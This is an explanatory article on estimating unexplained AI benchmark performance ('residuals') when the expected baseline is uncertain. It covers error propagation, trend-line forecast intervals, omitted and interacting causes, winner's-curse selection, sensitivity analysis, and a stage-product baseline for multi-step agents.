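# Estimating Unexplained AI Performance When the Expected Baseline Is Uncertain

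## What a performance residual is and how it is measured

A performance residual is the part of an AI model's test result that known causes don't explain. To measure it, evaluators estimate what the model should have scored, given what they know about it and about earlier models, and subtract that from its actual score. The residual matters because it can be an early sign of an unexpected ability or of a fault that the headline score hides.

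OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is a good first example of a model that scored above its forecast. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and fits a straight line to the models that held the top score on release. For models that do not reason at length before they answer, the only kind before September 2024, the line rises about 6 points a year. It reaches 134.3 on 17 December 2024, o1's release date in Epoch's data. o1 scored 142.7, which is 8.4 points higher. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next leading model on that date was 129.0 to 139.2, so the ordinary scatter of models around the line is a poor explanation for the gap. Two of the ten models used to fit the line came out after o1, but both are above the line, and without them the forecast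 would have been lower and the gap wider. An evaluator has to determine whether o1 could do something new or the forecast had left something out.

### Baseline, residual and counterfactual

The observed performance is the score that o1 got. The baseline is the performance that known causes predict, before anyone looks at the result. A known cause is a factor whose effect on scores evaluators can estimate separately: the amount of computation that went into training, say, or test questions that leaked into the training data (contamination), or a larger budget for each answer. The baseline for o1 is a crude one. Its only ingredient is the date, which stands in for everything that developers usually improve from one year to the next. The residual is then

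residual = observed performance − baseline = 142.7 − 134.3 = 8.4 points.

A counterfactual, which is easily confused with a baseline, is what the result would have been if one stated thing had been different. The counterfactual for "o1 without reasoning" is the score the same model would have gotten with the same data and computation but without the training that taught it to reason at length. The baseline, a trend line, gives only the score of a typical leading model of the older kind on that date. If o1 also had better training data than its contemporaries, the 8.4 points include the effect of that data, which a true counterfactual comparison would exclude.

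Evaluators report the same gap as a difference in points, a ratio, or months of progress, which is the difference divided by the trend's rate of improvement. The table reports o1's gap twice because Epoch also fits a line to the leading reasoning models, and that line rises 14 points a year.

| Line | Predicted for 17 December 2024 | Difference | Ratio | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
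| Non-reasoning models | 134.3 | +8.4 points | 1.06 | about 16 |
| Reasoning models | 141.0 | +1.6 points | 1.01 | about 1.4 |

The ratio is close to meaningless because the ECI has no true zero. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares such scales to Celsius, where 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. Epoch originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 on its index and now scores it at 150, only because the units changed. On the older scale, o1's ratio of 1.06 would be closer to 1.2. A residual in months is easier to understand, but it depends on how fast the trend was moving as well as on the gap.

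The larger change in the table comes from the choice of line. Against the older models, o1 was sixteen months early, and against other reasoning models it was about six weeks early. Strictly, the reasoning line is not a baseline for o1, because o1 is one of the thirteen models Epoch used to draw it. It does show that the residual shrinks once people recognise a cause and include it in the baseline.

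A positive residual may come from a new ability or from a cause the evaluator omitted, such as the model having seen some of the questions in training or having had ten times the usual budget. A negative residual can point to a hidden failure, such as a tool that kept crashing during the test or a model that refused questions it could have answered. It can also mean only that the evaluator set the baseline too high, since any error in the baseline appears in the residual with its sign reversed. The cause cannot be determined from the residual alone. Even "reasoning" is too simple a label for what set o1 apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, lists several changes that arrived within the same few months: developers spent more computation on each answer, they made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the last phase of training, and models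 began to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, the residual does not show how much each contributed to the 8.4 points.

### Mill's method and the economists' residual

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in *A System of Logic* (1843) as the method of residues. If circumstances A, B and C precede effects a, b and c, and earlier research has shown that A produces a and B produces b, then the remaining effect, c, must be the effect of C. Mill saw this as a variant of the experiment that compares a case with C to a case without it. The investigator deduces the case without C from the separate effects of A and B instead of observing it, which is how an evaluator arrives at a baseline. The method requires that the earlier findings about A and B are sound and that C is the only remaining cause. Since we can "never be quite certain" of the second condition,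 Mill wanted the investigator either to produce C on its own and test it, or to derive its effect from known laws. He also warned against subtracting the effects of things that never occur apart. Nobody has observed a body without heat, so any estimate of the effects of a body's other properties may already include some of the effects of heat. An evaluator has the same problem when estimating the effect of training computation from models whose data improved at the same time.

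Economists met this problem when they tried to explain national growth. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, compared the decade 1869–78 with the decade 1944–53. Net national product per head had roughly quadrupled, while the combined input of labour and capital per head had risen by only 14%. The residual was a rise of some 250% in output per unit of input, which Abramovitz called "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. The size of the residual depended on the accounting. The main calculation weighted labour and capital by their importance in the 1920s, and using 1870s weights instead raised the growth in combined input per head to 44% and cut the residual to 175%. The usual statistics also missed some inputs, such as spending on education and health, and the effects of these inputs made the residual larger.

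### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most residuals in AI start from a benchmark score, a percentage with a floor and a ceiling. The floor can be above zero, since random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and errors in the benchmark can keep the ceiling below 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between models, which can happen within months. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points...* Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%. Even a far stronger model could score at most 12 points higher, so its residual over Fable 5's level would be small.

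The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In the procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on the tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at tasks of that length about half the time, though it might need far less than eight hours to complete them.

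Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so the residual can be expressed as a ratio. If the trend predicts 20 hours and a model reaches 40, the ratio is 2, or one doubling. Converting that to months requires a doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that METR originally estimated seven months but noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to three to five. The same model is therefore seven months ahead under the first estimate and perhaps four under the second. Uncertainty about the pace of growth also affects the baseline. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 in which the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the forecaster raised the median to 24 because growth might have sped up.

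Measurement is imprecise for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the group's suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. For a model like that, measurement error alone could produce a ratio of 2. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

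### The capability index

A capability index deals with saturation by pooling many benchmarks, so that harder tests take over when strong models outgrow the easy ones. The statistics resemble item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together, from a table of who answered what. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, put models in the place of pupils and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

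score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, α is high and scores rise over a narrow range of capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

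Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that bring predicted scores closest to real ones. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and shrinking α to match. They therefore fixed the scale by setting D to 0 and α to 1 for one easy benchmark, WinoGrande. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so the steady rise of C over time is a finding, and an evaluator can use it to forecast without circular reasoning.

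On this scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has C = 2.65, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(2.65) = 1/(1 + 0.071), or 93%. GPT-4, with C = 1.60, has a predicted score of 83%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with D = 2.5 and α = 4, GPT-5's predicted score is σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.6), or 65%, and GPT-4's is only 3%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder benchmark.

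The same equation can also be used to estimate capability from a score. If GPT-5 scored 72% on the invented benchmark, 7 points above its baseline, solving for C would give 2.74, about 0.09 units more than expected. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in Ho and colleagues' data, so this is less than two months of progress. On WinoGrande, a score of 97% where the equation predicts 93% is a residual of only 4 points, but it implies C = 3.48, or eighteen months of progress. Near the ceiling, a handful of disputed answers can produce a difference this large.

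Ho and colleagues also found that C rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In their conversion, an increase of 0.55 in C multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so linear growth in C corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

The distance between two models on the index depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis points out that the logistic curve makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the step from 27% to 88% worth three (with α at 1). Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. The broad picture would stay the same, since Lewis finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But residuals depend on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

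A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks in many steps) and older question-and-answer tests. When the baseline is only a general index, a higher-than-predicted coding score may simply reflect the developer's priorities.

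## How errors in the baseline pass into the residual

Suppose a model scores 72 on a benchmark where known causes predict 64, which leaves a residual of 8 points. The score has a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's random error) of 2 points, because the model would have done slightly better or worse on a different sample of questions. The baseline has a standard error of 4 points, because the evaluator estimated it from earlier models and from incomplete information about the new one. Whether the residual reflects more than error in these two numbers depends on how their errors combine.

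### Bias and random error

Call the observed score O, the baseline E and the residual R. The score and the baseline each consist of a true value, marked here with a star, and an error:

O = O* + u

E = E* + v

R = O − E = (O* − E*) + u − v

The term in brackets is the residual the evaluator wants. Because the baseline error v is subtracted, a baseline that is 3 points too low makes the residual 3 points too high, no matter how carefully the evaluator measured the score.

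For random errors, the evaluator needs the typical size of u − v. Its square is u² + v² − 2uv, and averaging over many imagined repetitions gives

Var(R) = Var(O) + Var(E) − 2Cov(O,E)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard error. Cov(O,E) is the covariance, which is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction. The formula is a case of the law of propagation of uncertainty, part of the official guidance from the international committee that writes guides on measurement (JCGM, 2023).

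If the errors in the example are independent, the residual's variance is 2² + 4² = 20 and its standard error is about 4.5, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 17. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate standard errors for evaluation scores. An evaluator who counted only the score's error would put the residual four standard errors from zero, but including the baseline's error reduces that distance to 1.8. Testing with four times as many questions would halve the score's error but lower the residual's standard error only to 4.1, while halving the baseline's error would lower it to 2.8.

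The errors in O and E may well be correlated. If the evaluator built the baseline from other models' scores on the same questions, an unusually hard sample lowers both O and E, and some of the error cancels in the residual. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4, so the residual's variance falls to 12 and its standard error to 3.5.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) states the opposite about its own residual, the logarithm of predicted over observed success. It says that when the two estimates share tasks, their positive covariance makes a formula that assumes independence understate the variance. But the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the covariance is subtracted there too, and the formula overstates the variance. An understatement can come from overlap within the baseline, which is a product of success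 rates on short stages, because errors shared by those rates accumulate. The paper's advice to resample whole tasks, which keeps shared errors together, deals with both kinds of overlap.

Training compute is a likely source of bias. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the expected score by 5 points, and the developer used three times as much compute as the evaluator assumed. The baseline should then have been 2.4 points higher (5 × log₁₀(3)), which reduces the residual from 8 points to 5.6. Errors of this size are common. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its records "Confident" if they are accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of thirty. A thirtyfold underestimate would account for 7.4 of the 8 points.

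The baseline's standard error of 4 may already allow for uncertain compute, in which case the evaluator shouldn't count it again. But a standard error describes errors that vary from model to model and average out. If the evaluator consistently underestimates one developer's compute threefold, this adds the same 2.4 points to every residual. Averaging over sixteen of that developer's models would cut the random error from 4.5 to 1.1, if those errors were independent, but wouldn't reduce the bias. The average residual could then be two standard errors above zero solely because the evaluator underestimated compute.

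### The forecast error of a trend line

Many baselines are forecasts from a fitted line, like the 134.3 that o1 beat. Carnegie Mellon's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) splits the variance of such a forecast into two parts. Even if the evaluator knew the true line, the next model would fall above or below it by the usual scatter, σ, which contributes σ². The evaluator also has only an estimate of the line, based on n earlier models. The line's height at their average date t̄ has a variance of σ²/n. Its slope has a variance of σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the models' dates from t̄. An error in the slope matters more the further the forecast is from t̄, so at date t it contributes σ²(t − t̄)²/S. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

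forecast error = σ√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

With eight models, one at each of steps 1 to 8, and a scatter of 2 points, the average date is 4.5 and S is 42. For a forecast at step 9, the last term is 4.5²/42 = 0.48, so the forecast error is 2 × √(1 + 0.125 + 0.48), or about 2.5 points. The error rises to 3.1 points at step 12 and 4.1 at step 16. However many earlier models there are, it cannot fall below 2 points, because the new model's own scatter remains.

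Eight models also give only a rough estimate of σ. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* therefore multiplies the forecast error by a value from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which for eight models is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96. This makes the 95% interval at step 9 ±6.2 points. An evaluator who drew a band of ±3.9 points (1.96 × 2) around the line would treat a 5-point residual as a surprise even though it is inside the 95% interval.

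The 1 under the square root already includes the sampling noise in the new model's score, so adding the score's standard error would count that noise twice. Without the 1, the formula gives the error of the line alone, which is 1.6 points. Combining that with the score's standard error of 2 gives 2.5 again. If the baseline of 64 had come from this line, the 8-point residual would be outside the 95% interval.

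That conclusion depends on the trend continuing along the same line. Penn State restricts the formula to dates within the range of the data, but the next model's date always falls outside that range. The formula also doesn't account for a change in slope. If models had improved by 2 points a step and began to improve by 4 after step 8, the forecast for step 12 would be 8 points too low, and a model exactly on the new trend would have a residual of 8 points. The slope ratio, which divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one, also depends on where the analyst places the bend.

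An evaluator can at least check whether the baseline was already inaccurate before the new model was released. *Let Time Tell* (2026) does this in a study of how the US Supreme Court's *Heller* ruling of June 2008 affected background checks for handguns. Its baseline is extrapolated from the months before the ruling, and the uncertainty about the cumulative effect grows with every month of extrapolation. To rule out that the data had become noisier, the paper checks the residuals from before June 2008 and finds that their variance was stable.

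Models compared with the same baseline share its errors. If the baseline is too low in a given year, models released that year tend to have positive residuals. Five positive residuals against one baseline are therefore weaker evidence than five against separately estimated baselines.

### Omitted and badly measured causes

Suppose the new model had twice the budget per answer of earlier models, and doubling the budget raises the score by 3 points. A baseline that ignores the budget is then 3 points too low. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes this kind of bias as the omitted cause's "impact times its imbalance". The impact is how much the outcome changes with the cause, here 3 points per doubling. The imbalance is how much the cause differs between the cases being compared, here one doubling. If either is zero, omitting the cause creates no bias, so even a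 very important cause can be ignored if it is the same for the new model as for earlier ones.

As Mill warned, a cause left out of the baseline can also affect it if that cause always occurs with one that is included. For example, 2 of the 5 points attributed to each tenfold increase in compute might be due to training data that improved at the same time. The forecasts will be accurate as long as compute and data keep improving together. If a developer increases compute tenfold without improving the data, the baseline will be 2 points too high, and the model will appear to underperform.

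*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) contains an example of an omitted baseline. People planned trips with misleading advice from an AI, and their average performance after the advice ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across six conditions. The conditions had differed almost as much before anyone saw the advice. Adjusting for initial performance on the same cases weakened the evidence that complexity had an effect to p = 0.119. Before this adjustment, more complex tasks seemed to make people more vulnerable to the bad advice (p < 0.001). Average performance across all conditions hardly changed, from 0.473 before the advice to 0.457 after it.

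If an evaluator measures a cause badly, adding it to the baseline removes only part of its effect from the residual. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected real differences in temperature. The spurious link remained after controlling for the ratings in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples make the problem worse because they increase the analyst's confidence without correcting the error.

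Contamination is similarly hard to measure. Suppose leaked questions gave the new model 6 points more than they gave its predecessors, and the evaluator's measure of contamination has a reliability of 0.5. Random noise in the measure halves its fitted relationship with scores, so the evaluator subtracts about 3 points and leaves the other 3 in the residual. If leaks instead gave the new model 6 points less than its predecessors, the baseline should fall by 6 points but falls by only about 3, so the residual misses about 3 points of real ability. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports the same dependence on direction in epidemiology, where noise in the measurement of a background cause can exaggerate or conceal the effect of an exposure.

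### Causes that interact

Subtraction works only if each cause adds the same amount regardless of the others. Suppose an evaluator could test an ordinary model with old and new training data, at the old and the new budget, and got these scores:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old budget | 52 | 56 |
| New budget | 60 | 72 |

New data alone adds 4 points and the new budget alone adds 8. Adding both effects to the original score of 52 gives a baseline of 64, but an ordinary model with both changes scores 72. The residual of 8 exists because better data help more when the model has the budget to use them. The credit each change gets also depends on which one the evaluator accounts for first. If data come first, they get 4 points and the budget gets 16. If the budget comes first, it gets 8 and data get 12. Averaging the two orders is only a convention. Without the 72 in the bottom-right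 cell, an evaluator could not distinguish this interaction from a new ability.

Algorithms and compute seem to interact in this way. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain, much as Abramovitz measured the growth in output that labour and capital didn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional model as C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. In this model, doubling A doubles C at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefit depends heavily on scale. Developers using the most compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained far less. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older algorithm the researcher uses as the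 reference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 20 increases capability from 50 to a ceiling of 100. With T at 100, the same change increases it from 500 to 2,000. An evaluator who measured the improvement on small models would expect capability to double to 1,000 at the larger scale, and would find a residual of 1,000 that came only from the difference in scale. Causation might also run the other way, since developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they were already scaling up.

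### The most extreme of many results

People tend to notice a residual because it is large, and this selection also biases the residuals they notice upward. Suppose an evaluator calculates residuals for twenty models whose true residuals are all zero, each with an independent standard error of 4.5 points. The largest of the twenty will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero, or a little over 8 points, so the 8-point residual is unremarkable if it is the largest of twenty.

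A lucky score tends to fall when the evaluator repeats the test (regression to the mean). But a retest with fresh questions changes only the error in the score, and the error in the baseline stays the same. In the example, error in the baseline accounts for 16 of the 20 units of variance, so on average about four-fifths of the false residual, or 6.7 points, would remain after a retest against the same baseline. The evaluator could easily mistake what remains for confirmation that the residual is real.

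*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much picking the top scorer on a public leaderboard inflates its score. SWE-bench Verified then listed 173 models tested on 500 coding tasks, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the models again, and compared the winner's score on those tasks with its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times and scaled the average difference to the size of the full benchmark. By this estimate, the leaders' score was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose thirteen times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, first-place scores were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points.

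Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one population. It addresses only luck in the choice of tasks, so it would not remove the advantage of a model whose training data included the questions.

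Testing on separate data doesn't solve every problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on average but badly wrong where data are sparse. A decision-maker who picks the option with the best prediction ends up in that sparse region, and none of the predicted benefit is real, even though the option was chosen and evaluated on separate data. A baseline for an unusually large or unusually trained AI model is also a prediction based on few earlier examples.

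### Tipping points and bounds

An evaluator who cannot determine the baseline exactly can calculate how large an error would explain the whole residual. In the example, the true baseline would have to be 72, which is 8 points, or two standard errors, above the estimate. Expressing this error in terms of compute is more informative. At 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the developer would have to have used 10^(8/5), or about 40, times as much as the evaluator assumed. This exceeds even the thirtyfold range of Epoch's "Speculative" records, so an error in compute alone is unlikely to explain the whole residual.

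Several smaller errors could together account for the whole residual. An evaluator can bound their combined effect by giving each error a range. If the error in compute is worth between 0 and 2.4 points and the omitted budget between 0 and 3, the residual is between 2.6 and 8 before allowing for random error. Allowing up to 4 points for contamination lowers the bottom of the range to −1.4, so the evaluator can no longer be sure of the residual's sign. The lower end is pessimistic because it assumes that every error is at its worst at once, but ruling that out requires knowing how the errors are related. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists handling several biases at once as an open problem.

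A tipping point also has no set threshold for robustness. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) calculated tipping points for two groups of outcomes in the same application. The behaviour-based results were robust by any reasonable standard, but the conclusion for the questionnaire-based results depended more on the analyst's choice of cutoff.

### Sensitivity to an unknown cause

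Tipping points for compute or budget require the evaluator to have thought of those causes. Cinelli and Hazlett's method covers causes that nobody has named. It applies to a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor, such as a new training method, while holding other measured factors constant. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation that an omitted cause would have to explain, both in the factor and in the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. It needs only the estimate divided by its standard error, t, and the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients:

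f = t/√(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey from Darfur, in which people who had been physically harmed in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on support for peace, on a scale from 0 to 1. With t = 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. To judge whether an omitted cause that strong is plausible, they compare it with gender, which strongly affected whom the attackers targeted. A hidden cause as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of the variation in harm, and would reduce the estimate to 77% of its size. One three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, and the result might no longer be statistically significant. In the extreme case where omitted causes explained all the remaining variation in attitudes, they would need to explain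 only 2.2% of the variation in harm to eliminate the effect.

Comparing a hidden cause with a measured one can mislead, because omitting the hidden cause also distorts the measured one's apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a case with no true effect and a hidden cause exactly as strong as a measured one. The estimated effect was 0.5. A simple comparison with the measured cause implied that adjusting for the hidden cause would reduce the estimate to 0.31. The adjustment would actually reduce it to zero, which is the value their corrected bound gives.

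Suppose an evaluator has scores for 60 AI models and estimates that a new training method adds 8 points, with a standard error of 4.5 and 56 degrees of freedom. The robustness value is 21%, higher than in the Darfur study, although the estimate isn't statistically significant. A small, noisy sample can have a high robustness value because the value measures how strong hidden causes would have to be to reduce the estimate to zero, and it ignores sampling error. Cinelli and Hazlett also have a stricter version, which measures how strong hidden causes would have to be to make the estimate lose significance. Here it is zero because the estimate isn't significant to begin with.

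There is no general threshold for a reassuring robustness value. A value of 15% may be reassuring when the researcher knows how the cases came to differ, but it means little otherwise. AI evaluators usually don't know this. A developer also tends to introduce a training method along with other changes and use them all in its next models, so the models aren't independent cases. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts sensitivity analysis to factors that apply to whole groups by using group averages. Sensitivity analysis offers little protection when only one model is unusual, because anything unique to that model coincides perfectly with the residual, and the other models contain no information about it.

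### Using several baselines and fixing them in advance

An evaluator can account for several possible baselines by using Monte Carlo simulation, for which JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is the standard guide. The evaluator assigns probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input, which can include the choice of baseline, then draws one value for each input, calculates the residual, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose baselines of 61, 64 and 70 are equally credible, so that the residual is 11, 8 or 2, each with a standard error of 4.5. The average residual is 7, but the differences between the baselines raise its standard error to 5.8. About one simulated residual in eight is below zero, compared with one in 27 for the baseline of 64 alone.

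*Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* recommends a related approach, multiverse analysis, which recalculates a result for every defensible combination of choices instead of a few the analyst picked. Neither approach can include a cause that nobody has listed. Using many baselines can also be misleading if most are small variations on the same assumption, since that assumption then gets most of the weight.

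An evaluator who chooses among the three baselines after seeing the score can report a residual of 11 or of 2, and can defend either. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to calculate the prediction before they run the full task. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026), a study of planning systems, goes further. Before the evaluation, it fixes the baseline, the criteria for benefit and harm, the method for estimating uncertainty and the rules for reassessment. It also specifies in advance that a difference in cost counts as meaningful only if it is more than 1% of the reference cost.

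Setting the baseline in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but the baseline can still be wrong. If the developer later discloses three times the assumed compute, the evaluator should report both the original residual of 8 points and the corrected 5.6, and explain the change. The plan must also list the models and benchmarks the evaluator will examine. Otherwise the evaluator can set twenty baselines in advance, publish only the largest residual, and still end up with a false result of about 8 points.

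## Comparing an agent's short stages with the whole task

AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, usually fail more often on longer tasks, partly because there are more chances to make a mistake. In a position paper from July 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed a baseline that accounts for these extra chances. An evaluator tests the agent on short stages of a task, multiplies the success rates to predict how often it will complete the whole task, and compares the prediction with how often it completes the task without interruption. The baseline comes from the agent's own results, so it doesn't require a trend line or an estimate of training compute. But the result can depend on what the evaluator gives the agent at the start of each stage.

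### The product baseline

Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs, and it succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. If the repairs are no harder together than apart, it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A 41% success rate on the whole task would therefore show no weakness specific to long tasks, but a 10% rate would need another explanation.

To build this baseline, the evaluator divides the task into stages, each with its own test of completion. A checkpoint is the prepared situation in which the agent begins a stage: the files, the earlier conversation it can see, its instructions and its budget. If qᵢ is the success rate on stage i from a checkpoint where all earlier stages are complete, the prediction for the whole task is

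P_expected = ∏qᵢ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The chance of completing two stages is always the chance of completing the first times the chance of completing the second once the first is done, so the formula holds even if the stages aren't independent. It does assume that the checkpoint is equivalent to the state the agent would have reached by itself.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) links this idea to multilevel splitting, a method from the early 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events, and to two 2024 studies that used milestones to estimate an agent's chance of completing a whole task.

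With several tasks, the evaluator has to multiply the stage success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose the 80% is an average of 95% on the repairs in easy tasks and 65% on those in hard tasks. The agent should then complete 81% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, or 50% overall if there are equally many of each. Multiplying the average rates instead gives 41%, a baseline 9 points too low, which could hide a real shortfall.

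If every step has the same success rate p and the agent can't recover from errors, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the number of steps at which success falls to a rate s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For s = 50%, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of 69 steps, and an agent with 99.5% accuracy has a horizon of 138 steps. Raising accuracy per step by half a percentage point can therefore double the length of task an agent completes, so a sudden increase in a time horizon doesn't have to come from a new ability.

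### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues call their measure of the gap the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected/P_observed)

For the four repairs, Γ = ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41, so the predicted rate is about four times the observed one. A positive Γ means the agent did worse than expected, so its sign is the opposite of an ordinary residual's.

If the evaluator can also check each stage during the uninterrupted runs, the residual splits into a sum. Let rᵢ be the success rate on stage i among runs that completed every earlier stage. Then P_observed = ∏rᵢ and

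Γ = Σ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ)

*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results that can illustrate the calculation, although the paper doesn't include it. The "residual" in the title refers to a training method. A robot had to grasp a part, insert it and rotate it. The researchers tested each stage from states prepared by an expert program, and also tested the first two stages together and the whole task. The rates below for the whole task follow from those results if the first stage was equally hard in both settings.

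| Stage | Success from expert states | Success during the whole task | Contribution to Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0 |
| Insert | 92.2% | 56.4% | 0.49 |
| Rotate | 99.2% | 98.2% | 0.01 |
| All three | 90.0% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Nearly the whole shortfall appears at the insertion stage, but the cause was probably that the robot grasped the part in ways that passed the grasping stage's test but made insertion difficult. When the researchers added a training reward that accounted for later stages, success on the whole task rose to 85.6%, while insertion from expert states stayed almost the same, at 91.4%. The new prediction is 87.3%, so Γ fell to 0.02. Peng and colleagues warn that the sum shows the stage where a problem appears, which may be later than the stage where it began.

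The residual also has sampling error. If the evaluator runs stage i mᵢ times and the whole task m₀ times, and all runs are independent, its variance is approximately

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ(1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed)

With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the whole task, the four repairs contribute 0.02 to the variance and the whole task contributes 0.18. The standard error is 0.45, and the 95% interval for Γ runs from 0.53 to 2.29. The prediction is therefore between 1.7 and 10 times the true success rate. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the whole-task runs, of which only five succeeded, so extra runs of the whole task would narrow the interval far more than extra runs of the repairs.

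### Errors in the stage rates

The residual of 1.41 would be zero if the true success rate on each repair were 0.56, because 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10. The measured rate of 0.80 is unlikely to be that far off. If the agent had completed the whole task 30% of the time, Γ would have been 0.31, and a true rate of 0.74 on each repair would have reduced it to zero. With 50 runs per repair, 0.74 is only about one standard error below 0.80. Chance alone would rarely make all four measured rates that much too high, but checkpoints that made every repair slightly easier could.

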